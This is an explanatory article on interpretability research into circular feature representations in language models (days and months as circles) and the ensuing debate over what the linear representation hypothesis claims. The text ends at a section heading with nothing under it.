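# Joshua Engels and the debate over the linear representation hypothesis

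## The one-direction view of features and the circles reported in May 2024

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks store information. In its older form, it has two parts: each feature of the input lies along a single direction in activation space, and a network's internal state is a sum of such features. It matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, because researchers who accept it know what to look for. In May 2024, Joshua Engels of MIT and four co-authors challenged the first part. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), the conference version of their May 2024 paper, reports that some language models store the days of the week and the months of the year as circles.

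A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses 768 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as "this word is a weekday".

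The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the general version as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in which each W is the direction of one feature and each x is its strength. They expected networks to work this way because most of a network's computation is linear.

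If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, GPT-2 small could store only 768 features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that, when each feature was active only rarely, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions by using directions that were not quite perpendicular. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

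Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate features in superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained one on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model and examined a dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail. An SAE reconstructs each activation as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, the d's are the dictionary directions and the f's are non-negative strengths. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so only a few directions are active at a time.

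In the final version of their paper, after much discussion of what "linear" should mean, Engels and colleagues separated two claims that had historically been combined in the hypothesis. They disputed the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, but not the claim that activations are simple sparse sums of those representations.

Ziming Liu and colleagues in 2022, and Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) plotted the vectors that represent each token's position in the prompt and found that they trace a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. But those vectors don't represent anything a text is about. Nobody had yet shown a circle that represented an ordinary concept in a model trained on ordinary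 text and affected the model's answers.

### What counts as a two-dimensional feature

Because anyone can bundle two unrelated features and call the pair two-dimensional, Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

One condition is that the feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place name. The two occur together all the time, but according to the paper, knowing one gives no information about the other, so it makes more sense to count them as two features than one.

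The other condition is that the feature is a mixture. For some share of the inputs, b stays at zero while a varies, and the remaining inputs lie somewhere else. For example, if each dog breed has its own direction and no token names two breeds, then the "breed" feature is a collection of smaller features that never occur together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. A circle is irreducible. It is not separable because, whatever the axes, a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates are never independent. It is not a mixture because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no coordinate stays constant across a large group of inputs.

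Real activations are noisy and almost never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each yes-or-no test with a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. It measures, in bits, how much can be learned about one coordinate from the other when the axes are chosen to separate them as well as possible. A high value is evidence that the feature is irreducible. For two-dimensional point clouds, they tried 1,000 angles and kept the minimum.

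The mixture index measures the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a single straight line. Formally, it is the largest probability, over all directions v and offsets c, that |v·f + c| is less than ε times the root-mean-square of v·f + c, with ε set to 0.1. A high value is evidence against irreducibility. In an example from the reading notes *Notes on Geometry Papers*, 60% of the tokens use mostly one direction and 40% use mostly another. Choosing v along the second direction puts the 60% near zero, so the index is about 0.60.

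The weekday points in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits for separability and 0.475 for mixture. Among the paper's synthetic examples, a feature built to be irreducible scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and one built to be reducible scored 0.37 bits and 0.64, so the weekdays fall between the two on both measures. *Notes on Geometry Papers* reports that, among the groups of SAE directions in GPT-2, separability was mostly below 0.2 bits and the mixture index mostly above 0.4. On those figures, the evidence that the weekday feature is irreducible comes mainly from its separability score. A mixture index of 0.475 means that almost half of the points fit inside one thin band, which is a lot for a circle. This is partly because the points bunch at the seven corners of a heptagon, and Engels and colleagues note that a continuous ring would have scored lower.

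### How the circles turned up

Although an SAE learns single directions, it should still help researchers find circular features. If a model stores a feature as a circle and an SAE has only two directions with which to reconstruct it, both must be active for practically every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with more directions available will do better by spreading many of them around the circle, so that only those near a given point are active. Those directions all lie in the same plane and many of them are close together, so a researcher who groups the SAE's directions by similarity should find the whole circle in one group.

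Engels and colleagues tested this approach on synthetic data before applying it to a language model. With one circle and two dictionary directions, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used both directions on every point. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle and the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 to about 1.27. Their exact positions varied between training runs, which makes sense because a circle has no preferred directions. The team then hid two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 directions. Clustering those directions recovered the two planes almost perfectly.

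On real models the procedure had three steps.

1. Group the SAE's dictionary directions by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two directions point the same way.
2. Take one group, run many activations through the SAE, and rebuild each activation from that group alone. Drop any activation for which no direction in the group is active. This strips away everything else that the model was storing for the token.
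3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the rebuilt points vary most, and look at the resulting plots or score them with the two indices.

For GPT-2 small, Engels and his coauthors took an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 7 and grouped its roughly 25,000 dictionary directions into 1,000 clusters. Three of the clusters, for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century, formed circles in calendar order. The circles for days and months were clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first component measured something like intensity. Intensity corresponds to the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

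For Mistral AI's model Mistral 7B, the team trained its own SAEs, each with 65,536 directions, on over a billion tokens. In layer 8, they again found circles for the days and the months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

The separability and mixture indices narrow the search for circles, but a person still has to recognise them. The team found the GPT-2 circles by eye and scored the clusters to see whether the indices ranked the circles highly. When they multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index and ranked all 1,000 clusters on the product, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. That is good agreement, but 27 clusters outranked the months, and most of those had no shape that anyone could interpret. A different way of combining the two indices kept days and years near the top, at 8th and 12th, but sent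 months down to 105th.

The search found few circles. In a comment under Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), one of the paper's authors described looking through thousands of panels of interactive plots, covering 500 clusters in GPT-2 and about 2,000 in Mistral 7B. Most were not obviously interesting, and in Mistral only the days and the months stood out. The author acknowledged that the method might be at fault, and later work gives this some support. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between directions "need not suffice to find manifolds", their word for circles and other curved shapes. They instead group directions by which ones fire together or avoid firing together. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much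 of that team works, shows several more shapes that this method found in Llama 3.1 8B. Engels and colleagues had also tried a measure of joint firing in 2024 and found nothing interesting, so it evidently matters how joint firing is measured. The short list of circles from 2024 is therefore weak evidence that such features are rare.

### Calendar arithmetic

A circle in a plot might be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, Engels and colleagues looked for a task in which a circle would help, and chose questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These questions require modular addition, because the count starts again at Monday after Sunday. Seven days and seven durations make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations make 144 month prompts. They scored a model as correct if it ranked the right day or month above all the others.

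| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Guessing | 1 in 7 (14%) | 1 in 12 (8%) |

These were small open models even in 2024, and their errors followed patterns. Mistral got every weekday question right for durations of one or two days and every question wrong for seven days, and 13 of its 18 errors were exactly one day short. Llama, from Meta, answered "Tuesday" or "Thursday" in 18 of its 20 errors. Both models did no better than chance when the researchers posed the same sort of problem in bare notation, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)". GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so having a circle is not enough, and the researchers had to use Mistral and Llama to test whether models use the circles.

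To test whether the model uses the circle, the researchers changed the activation while the model ran and checked whether the answer changed to match. They first took the activations on the day token (the "Monday" in the prompt) and kept the five directions along which those activations varied most. Within those five dimensions they fitted a circular probe, a linear map that sends each activation as close as possible to its proper place on a circle. If Monday is day 0, Tuesday day 1 and so on, day α belongs at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). For months, the formula uses 12 instead of 7.

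To change the day from Monday to Thursday, the researchers wrote Thursday's ideal point on the circle into the activation and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. They copied nothing from a real Thursday prompt, so the model had only a pair of coordinates to work from at that token and layer. They averaged the rest because a model may keep backup copies of the day elsewhere in the activation, and a leftover "Monday" could outweigh the new "Thursday". For comparison, they also replaced the entire activation with one from a real prompt about the target day, replaced only its top five principal components, and replaced the whole activation with the average.

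In the early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, for both models and both tasks. It usually beat replacing only the five principal components and leaving the rest of the original activation in place. In Mistral, the effect faded at around layers 15 to 17 because the model had by then copied the day to the last token of the prompt, so changes at the original token came too late.

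Engels and colleagues also tested points in layer 5 of Mistral that no real day would occupy. They tried 100 angles, at distances from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius, and recorded which day the model named. From the pattern of answers, they concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle.

The circle also appeared without the probe, which might have found one only because it was built to look for one. SAE clustering had found a plane in Mistral without any knowledge of the task, and when the researchers projected the activations from the weekday prompts into that plane, the days again formed a circle. Interventions there worked nearly as well as those using the probe. They were measured by average logit difference, which is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so more negative is better. At layer 8, the SAE plane reached -2.01,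 against -2.58 for the probe fitted on the task. At layer 6, the layer-8 probe no longer worked (0.029), while the SAE plane still reached -2.32. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the SAE may have found a more accurate, or at least more robust, representation than their probe had.

Engels and his coauthors found where the answer day ends up in the model, but not how the model combines "Monday" with "two" to get it. By swapping the outputs of individual components between prompts, they traced the addition to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, acting on the last token. They also found traces of a circle for the answer day there. At layer 29 of Mistral, the starting day and the duration, treated as plain labels, accounted for 70.4% of the variation in the activations. Adding a circle for the answer day raised that to 84.6%.

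Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The interventions support a somewhat narrower claim, that a position on the circle is enough to determine which day or month the model counts from. Engels and colleagues believed they were the first to show this for any concept in a language model. But the model could also hold the same information in other forms, which is why they had to average everything else away.

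Engels and his co-authors did not know why they had found so few interpretable circles. They suggested that they might have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, that most such features might need more than two dimensions, that their clustering might have been too weak, or that there might not be many to find. Their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, describing how points are distributed but not what the model does with them. They softened it into indices, which give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility rather than a yes-or-no answer. They called their evidence for a revised, multi-dimensional version of the superposition hypothesis preliminary, and left open for future work whether models ever use these representations in a way that requires them to be non-linear.

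## Responses from July 2024 on: does a circle contradict linearity?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first presented their circles under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the first dispute was over the word "linear". Interpretability researchers had been using it for two different properties, and whether a circle counts against linearity depends on which property the word refers to.

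### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah of Anthropic, who had co-written *Toy Models of Superposition*, addressed the question in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Olah wrote that the circles had helped the team realise that some of its writing was unclear. According to Olah, the definition of a linear representation in *Toy Models* conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The team had promised an appendix on multi-dimensional features in 2022 but never published it.

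Olah proposed using "linear" only for the mathematical property, which has two parts. Under "composition as addition", the activation for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors. Under "intensity as scaling", a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

The weekday circle can meet both conditions. If u and v are perpendicular directions that span the circle's plane, a token that names day number α with intensity r contributes r(cos(2πα/7)u + sin(2πα/7)v) to the activation. The model adds this contribution to everything else it stores about the token.

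For addition to work, changing Monday to Thursday should alter only the day-of-the-week term, and other features should not affect that term. Suppose the direction for "first word of a sentence" pointed partly towards Thursday in the plane. A Monday at the start of a sentence would then look slightly like a Thursday. This does not happen if the plane is perpendicular to the other features, or nearly so under superposition. Olah noted that perpendicularity is sufficient but not strictly necessary.

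Under the scaling condition, doubling r moves Monday's point twice as far from the centre without changing its angle, so each day has its own "ray", a half-line running outwards from the centre. As r falls to zero, the circle shrinks to a point. Olah thought this condition was the more interesting one because it limits the shapes a feature can take. It allows a circle around the zero point, since no ray meets the circle twice. It rules out a spiral of dates, with each week one lap further out, because an intense Monday would be indistinguishable from the Monday of a later week.

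The 2024 experiments provide more evidence about scaling than about addition. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's weekday point to various distances from the centre, the model's answer depended on the angle, as scaling requires. The cone in GPT-2, whose radius represents intensity, also fits scaling, but it is weaker evidence because an SAE builds its output from fixed directions and so tends to produce rays anyway. The experiments provide less evidence about addition because the interventions replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average, so the other features could not interfere.

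Olah considered the mathematical property "much deeper" than one-dimensionality because it helps researchers interpret weights. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, so a researcher can work out what the weights do to the weekday circle and to the other features separately, then add the results. This holds whether a feature has one coordinate or two. If features didn't combine linearly, researchers couldn't interpret the weights this way, and Olah wrote that the field would be "back to the drawing board". Multi-dimensional features would require little change to most interpretability work and might make it easier.

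Probes and steering also still work, because any one ray is a direction with a fixed meaning. A researcher can probe for Tuesday along its ray or steer by pushing an activation along it. But a probe for one day also responds to its neighbours. On an evenly spaced circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.62. A probe that reads 1 for Tuesday reads 0.62 for an equally intense Monday, and a Monday 1.6 times as intense reads the same as Tuesday.

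Olah considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but wasn't confident about how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. Olah also suspected that models might bend circles through extra dimensions, because neighbouring points on a circle have nearly parallel vectors and are hard to distinguish. If so, some of the variation outside a two-dimensional plot would be part of the representation, although it looks like noise. But for the calendar questions, the interventions suggest that two dimensions were nearly enough.

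If each day has its own ray, one could also describe the circle as seven one-dimensional features. Olah thought a description like this was probably available for any multi-dimensional feature. Continuity would favour the circle. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the named days also have meaning, which a list of seven days leaves out. Olah counted this only as "some evidence" and was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

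### Networks that use length for position

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, described a code that does break Olah's conditions. They credited Engels and colleagues with challenging the one-dimensionality part of the hypothesis, but agreed with Olah that it was the less important part and challenged the other one themselves.

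They studied recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single vector, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order. The researchers trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly, and those with 128 numbers or more made almost no mistakes.

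The obvious way to do this is to give each position in the sequence its own subspace. To test this, the team learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the values for some positions with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network produced exactly the sequence the swap should give. They ran a similar test for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols, and a third for the code they eventually proposed, which they called an onion.

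| Share of edits that worked, by size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In an onion representation, the network writes every symbol into the same dimensions, each at a smaller scale than the one before. If the scale fell tenfold each time, the sequence b, d, a would become e_b + 0.1e_d + 0.01e_a, where each e is the vector for a symbol. The output layer picks the dominant symbol, b. The network then receives b as its next input and subtracts e_b, which leaves d dominant. It repeats this until it has output the whole sequence. The scales come from the network's gates, which control how much of each new input it writes into the hidden state. In the small networks,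 all the gates close gradually and together, whereas in the largest, individual gates close sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own dimensions.

To edit an onion, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. With a hidden state of 64 numbers, this worked 87% of the time, but only 21% when they removed the exponential decay from the scale. The edit also worked on the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion. The case for onions in the small networks also depends on the failure of the other two edits and on the results from probes. Neither linear probes nor small neural networks could read the whole sequence from the hidden state at once, and only probes that peeled off one symbol at a time succeeded.

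An idealised onion is still a sum of vectors, but it breaks the scaling condition because length determines position. "d in second place" and "d in third place" lie on the same ray, so no single direction can isolate a position. If length drops tenfold from each position to the next, a probe that outputs 1 for a d in second place outputs 10 for a d in first place. The weekday circle doesn't have this problem, because a linear map recovers both of its coordinates.

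The result refutes the claim that neural networks always use linear representations, but the networks studied were very different from language models. Onions were the only solution the researchers found in networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, on one artificial task. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to fit into 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues argued that large language models may face a similar constraint, because they have far more features than dimensions. But items can be read from an onion only in order or in reverse, which is little use to a model that needs to look up an arbitrary item. The team did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

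### Whether everything in a model is a feature

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, made a separate argument in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith distinguished a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features that way. Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported, but argued that even many examples of linear features are not much evidence for the strong one, since researchers may simply be collecting the cases that fit. Csordás and colleagues had a related worry, that the field was converging on methods that can find only linear solutions.

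Smith's main reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess player, human or machine, chooses moves by consulting an internal picture of the board. Some mechanism still has to choose a move from the picture. If it consults an explicit rule about knights, another mechanism has to apply that rule, and so on. At some point a mechanism must behave correctly without consulting anything. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A network could have tacit knowledge of how knights move, spread over many circuits, with no direction that stands for the rule.

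There is a second problem even if every variable does have a direction. Researchers usually try to understand a feature by looking at the text that activates it. A variable that counts the steps of some internal procedure might have a direction but make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure. Both problems matter for a safety strategy that Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models*, which is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Tacit knowledge would not appear on the list, and a researcher might not recognise the step counter.

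In a comment under the essay, Smith cited the circles as proof that the one-dimensional picture was at least incomplete. Smith allowed that defenders might restate the circles in terms of single directions, but only "by adding a lot of epicycles". Olah's wider definition is a simpler way to account for them because it admits circles directly. That definition does not answer the argument from tacit knowledge, because a circle is as explicit a representation as a line.

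### The revised paper

Engels and colleagues responded in a second version of their paper, which cites Csordás and colleagues and so dates from August 2024 or later. They kept the title but added a footnote in which they wrote that the discussion had produced "a consensus" that the linear representation hypothesis has two parts. They cited Olah, Csordás and colleagues, and Jake Mendel, whose own objection concerned what superposition can explain about the arrangement of features. They agreed that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles are non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension, which is what they had meant in the title. For the 2025 conference version, they changed "Linear" in the title to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

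Engels and his coauthors had little to concede, because their own hypothesis was already additive. They write an activation as V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each f is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates and each V is a matrix that places it in activation space. The subspaces of different features must be nearly perpendicular. The earlier linear hypothesis used the same kind of sum, with single directions instead of small subspaces.

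But the footnote uses "linear" more loosely than Olah does. Anything drawn in a plane lies in a two-dimensional subspace, including the spiral of dates that fails the scaling condition. So the two sides agreed about addition, but Engels and colleagues did not adopt Olah's restriction on shape. They also expected more disruption to existing methods than Olah did. In the published discussion, they questioned whether individual SAE features are the right units for explaining a model's computation if some features are multi-dimensional. Someone who studies an SAE's directions one at a time could miss the circle they form together.

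The second version also has an experiment on continuity that the May version lacks. The definition of an irreducible feature does not require continuity, but Engels and colleagues noted that it would strengthen the impression that the circle represents time as a continuous quantity. The experiment resembles Olah's midnight example, but they do not say what prompted it.

They gave Mistral 7B short phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", for all seven days, and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane that best separated the plain weekday names. The "very early" points shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next. They reported similar results for "morning" and "evening".

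Olah had asked for this kind of evidence, but it comes from a plot, not an intervention. Layer 30 is also well past the point where changes to the day token stopped affecting the answers to the calendar questions. The plot doesn't rule out seven separate features, either. If "very late on Monday" activated Monday's direction strongly and Tuesday's weakly, their sum would also land between the two days. An equal mixture would be only a tenth closer to the centre than the circle itself. The earlier sweep of angles doesn't settle this, because the researchers recorded only which of the seven days the model ranked highest. Other researchers re-tested continuity in 2026.

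### Definitions in 2026

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) divide the hypothesis differently, into two claims about features, which they treat as functions that assign a number zᵢ to each text. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, with a fixed vector aᵢ for each feature. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe, a vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is within a small error ε of zᵢ. Elhage and colleagues had written as though accessibility followed from representation.

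Garg and colleagues showed that a model needs more dimensions if linear probes must be able to read its features. Suppose a model has m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, older results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. With linear probes, the number needed grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any decoding method is allowed, and nearly quadruples them with linear probes.

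The extra dimensions are needed to limit interference. A linear probe picks up a little of every other active feature, so their construction holds each contribution below ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Making vectors that close to perpendicular takes many more dimensions. Even so, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis requires.

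These definitions sort the 2024 examples differently. An ideal onion satisfies linear representation, since each combination of symbol and place has its own fixed vector and the hidden state is their sum. But it fails linear accessibility, because a probe for one place also responds to the others. The weekday circle can satisfy both if its two coordinates count as two features. But then the definitions don't capture that the two coordinates belong together, which was what interested Engels and colleagues.

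Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that there is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". Some researchers mean that a concept is a constant offset between activations, such as those for "king" and "queen". Others mean that a linear probe can read the concept, that activations are sums of feature vectors, or that a feature occupies a subspace. Yao and colleagues distinguish these claims by asking which changes of coordinates leave each one true.

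If someone replaces every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix that may stretch or skew the space, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its readings the same. Because the two transform differently, a researcher who wants to use one as the other needs a further assumption about lengths and angles.

Yao and colleagues use the day and month circles to show that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional, because an invertible linear map sends planes to planes just as it sends lines to lines. Such a map keeps the weekdays in one plane and in calendar order, but it can stretch their circle into an ellipse with unequal gaps between the days. The claim that the weekdays need two dimensions therefore requires fewer assumptions than the claim that they form a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles with cosine similarity and PCA, which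 both depend on how lengths and angles are defined.

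## Superposition and the reason related features form circles, 2024 to 2026

By the end of the argument over the word "linear", Engels and most of the critics agreed that language models build activations as sums of features. This does not explain why models represent Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. In mid-2024, researchers began to ask where that order comes from.

### Two versions of the superposition hypothesis

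In the original superposition hypothesis, as Engels and colleagues paraphrase it, the activation x(t) for an input t is a sum of numbers times vectors:

x(t) = v₁f₁(t) + v₂f₂(t) + …

Their own version replaces the numbers with irreducible features and the vectors with matrices:

x(t) = **V**₁**f**₁(t) + **V**₂**f**₂(t) + …

Like the original vectors, the matrices must be nearly perpendicular, which means any unit vector in the weekday plane has a dot product of at most some small δ with any unit vector in the month plane.

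Engels and colleagues call the new version stricter than the old one, even though it allows circles. For the weekday circle, **Vf** expands into one vector times a cosine plus another vector times a sine, which is the kind of sum the original hypothesis describes. The original puts no limit on how the separate f's depend on each other, whereas the new version requires coordinates that depend on each other to be in the same feature. Irreducibility also forbids grouping independent coordinates into one feature.

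Neither version determines the order of the days. If a model put Tuesday opposite Monday and Friday next to Monday, the seven points could still form the same heptagon and have the same separability and mixture scores.

### Mendel's objection

Jake Mendel, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote about this gap in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Mendel imagined explaining an activation space to someone who then has to build a working copy of it. The explanation would include a list of perhaps 100 million features and the rule that activations are weighted sums of their vectors. If superposition fully explained the space, the builder could use almost any set of nearly perpendicular vectors, or at most would also need the correlations between features. Mendel argued that a model would find such a copy less usable, because the original positions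 of the vectors carry information. Giving the builder the original vectors would fix the copy without explaining their positions.

Mendel's main example was the weekdays. Mendel found it interesting "that they are in order", but not very surprising that they had similar vectors or shared a subspace. Mendel suspected that such structure was common and that researchers had found circles first because of a streetlight effect, since circles are easy to plot in two dimensions and earlier work on modular addition had taught people to look for them.

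Eric Michaud, a co-author of the circles paper, replied that their search had found few interesting shapes, and in Mistral only those for days of the week and months of the year. Michaud also listed twelve GPT-2 clusters with possible structure. Several of these were lines, such as numbers in order of value, "up" against "down", and Republican against Democrat. Michaud agreed with Mendel that features are not simply independent, nearly perpendicular directions. Another reader then asked whether people looking at flat slices of spaces with up to five dimensions would notice only flat shapes, since a four-dimensional cube might look like a circle from the wrong angle.

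This worry applied even to the circles. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, scaled Mistral's day and month vectors to the same length and plotted them in three dimensions. The points still formed loops, but the loops bent far up and down in the third dimension, which the 2024 plots had left out.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

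Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, has described a hypothetical model that challenges both versions of the hypothesis. The model has a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", each with its own direction. These directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so each animal is also a particular combination of values for the fifty attributes.

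Some of the model's circuits use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies, so both sets are features of the model. The animal features sum to the activation, and so do the attribute features, so adding all 1,050 together gives twice the activation. A researcher who describes the model in terms of animals will find that a circuit for size has a thousand small connections, while one who uses attributes will find fifty connections wherever the model looks up a fact about elephants.

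Unlike the weekday circle, each feature in Bushnaq's example has only one dimension. A linear probe can read each feature, but no single list of features adds up to the activation. Treating the whole subspace as one fifty-dimensional feature doesn't help much, because the model uses the same "size" direction for houses and economies.

Some readers objected that this model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, and so could not represent a tiny elephant. Bushnaq replied that it could add the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction, with interference of around 1/√50, or 0.14. The weekday plane has the same ambiguity on a small scale. A circuit that stores a fact about Fridays could read one direction, while a circuit that counts forward from Friday would need both coordinates.

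### Features that help to reconstruct each other

Mendel had allowed that correlations between features might be part of the explanation, and evidence that they matter soon followed. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE with about 16,000 directions, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the directions by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch, then grouped them again by cosine similarity. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. Directions for code and mathematics, for example, were close together. So features that occur together tend to have similar directions, at least on a coarse scale, but this doesn't explain why.

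Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a reason. They study autoencoders that compress many feature strengths into m numbers and then reconstruct them. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features, b is a fixed offset, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference. When features are unrelated, it is noise, and the network does best to keep the dot products small or negative and let the ReLU remove what is left. But when features occur together, the interference contains useful evidence. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so a positive dot product between the two lets "December" push the estimate for "Christmas" in the right direction.

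To see when a network would use this, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve features whose correlations run in a ring, so that each feature occurs most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposed pairs. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs. In each pair, an active feature makes its partner's estimate negative, and the ReLU sets that estimate to zero. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

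In this toy model, circles form because the network has too few dimensions for its features. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours circles. Filtering out interference requires the squared weights to add up to roughly the number of features, but if the network keeps only the m strongest patterns of correlation, the squared weights need only add up to m.

The same thing happened with real text. Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each chunk of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers. "January" appeared more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the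 months they occur with. If a chunk mentioned every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so the autoencoder did not wrongly add "Christmas" when it reconstructed the record.

A network can rely heavily on context. For example, the autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when given no other words, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test chunks that contained the word.

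These networks are much simpler than language models. A chunk of Wikipedia can contain several months, whereas each point in the plots by Engels and colleagues came from a token that named one day or month. The circle also depends on the autoencoder's size. As the autoencoder grew, the months became perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals from one to ten were still arranged in order.

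Prieto and colleagues think some circles don't come from correlations. In a network trained on modular addition, each pair of integers appears only once, so there are no correlations, but a circle still forms because the network computes with sines and cosines. They call a quantity like this "value-coding", in contrast to a "presence-coding" feature such as "this token is the word cat". They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether the arrangement matches what occurs together in the data. The arrangement of the months does match, which suggests that correlations produced their circle. But a language model could still learn to calculate with a circle that arose this way, so the check doesn't show what the circle is used for.

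### Why the months form a circle

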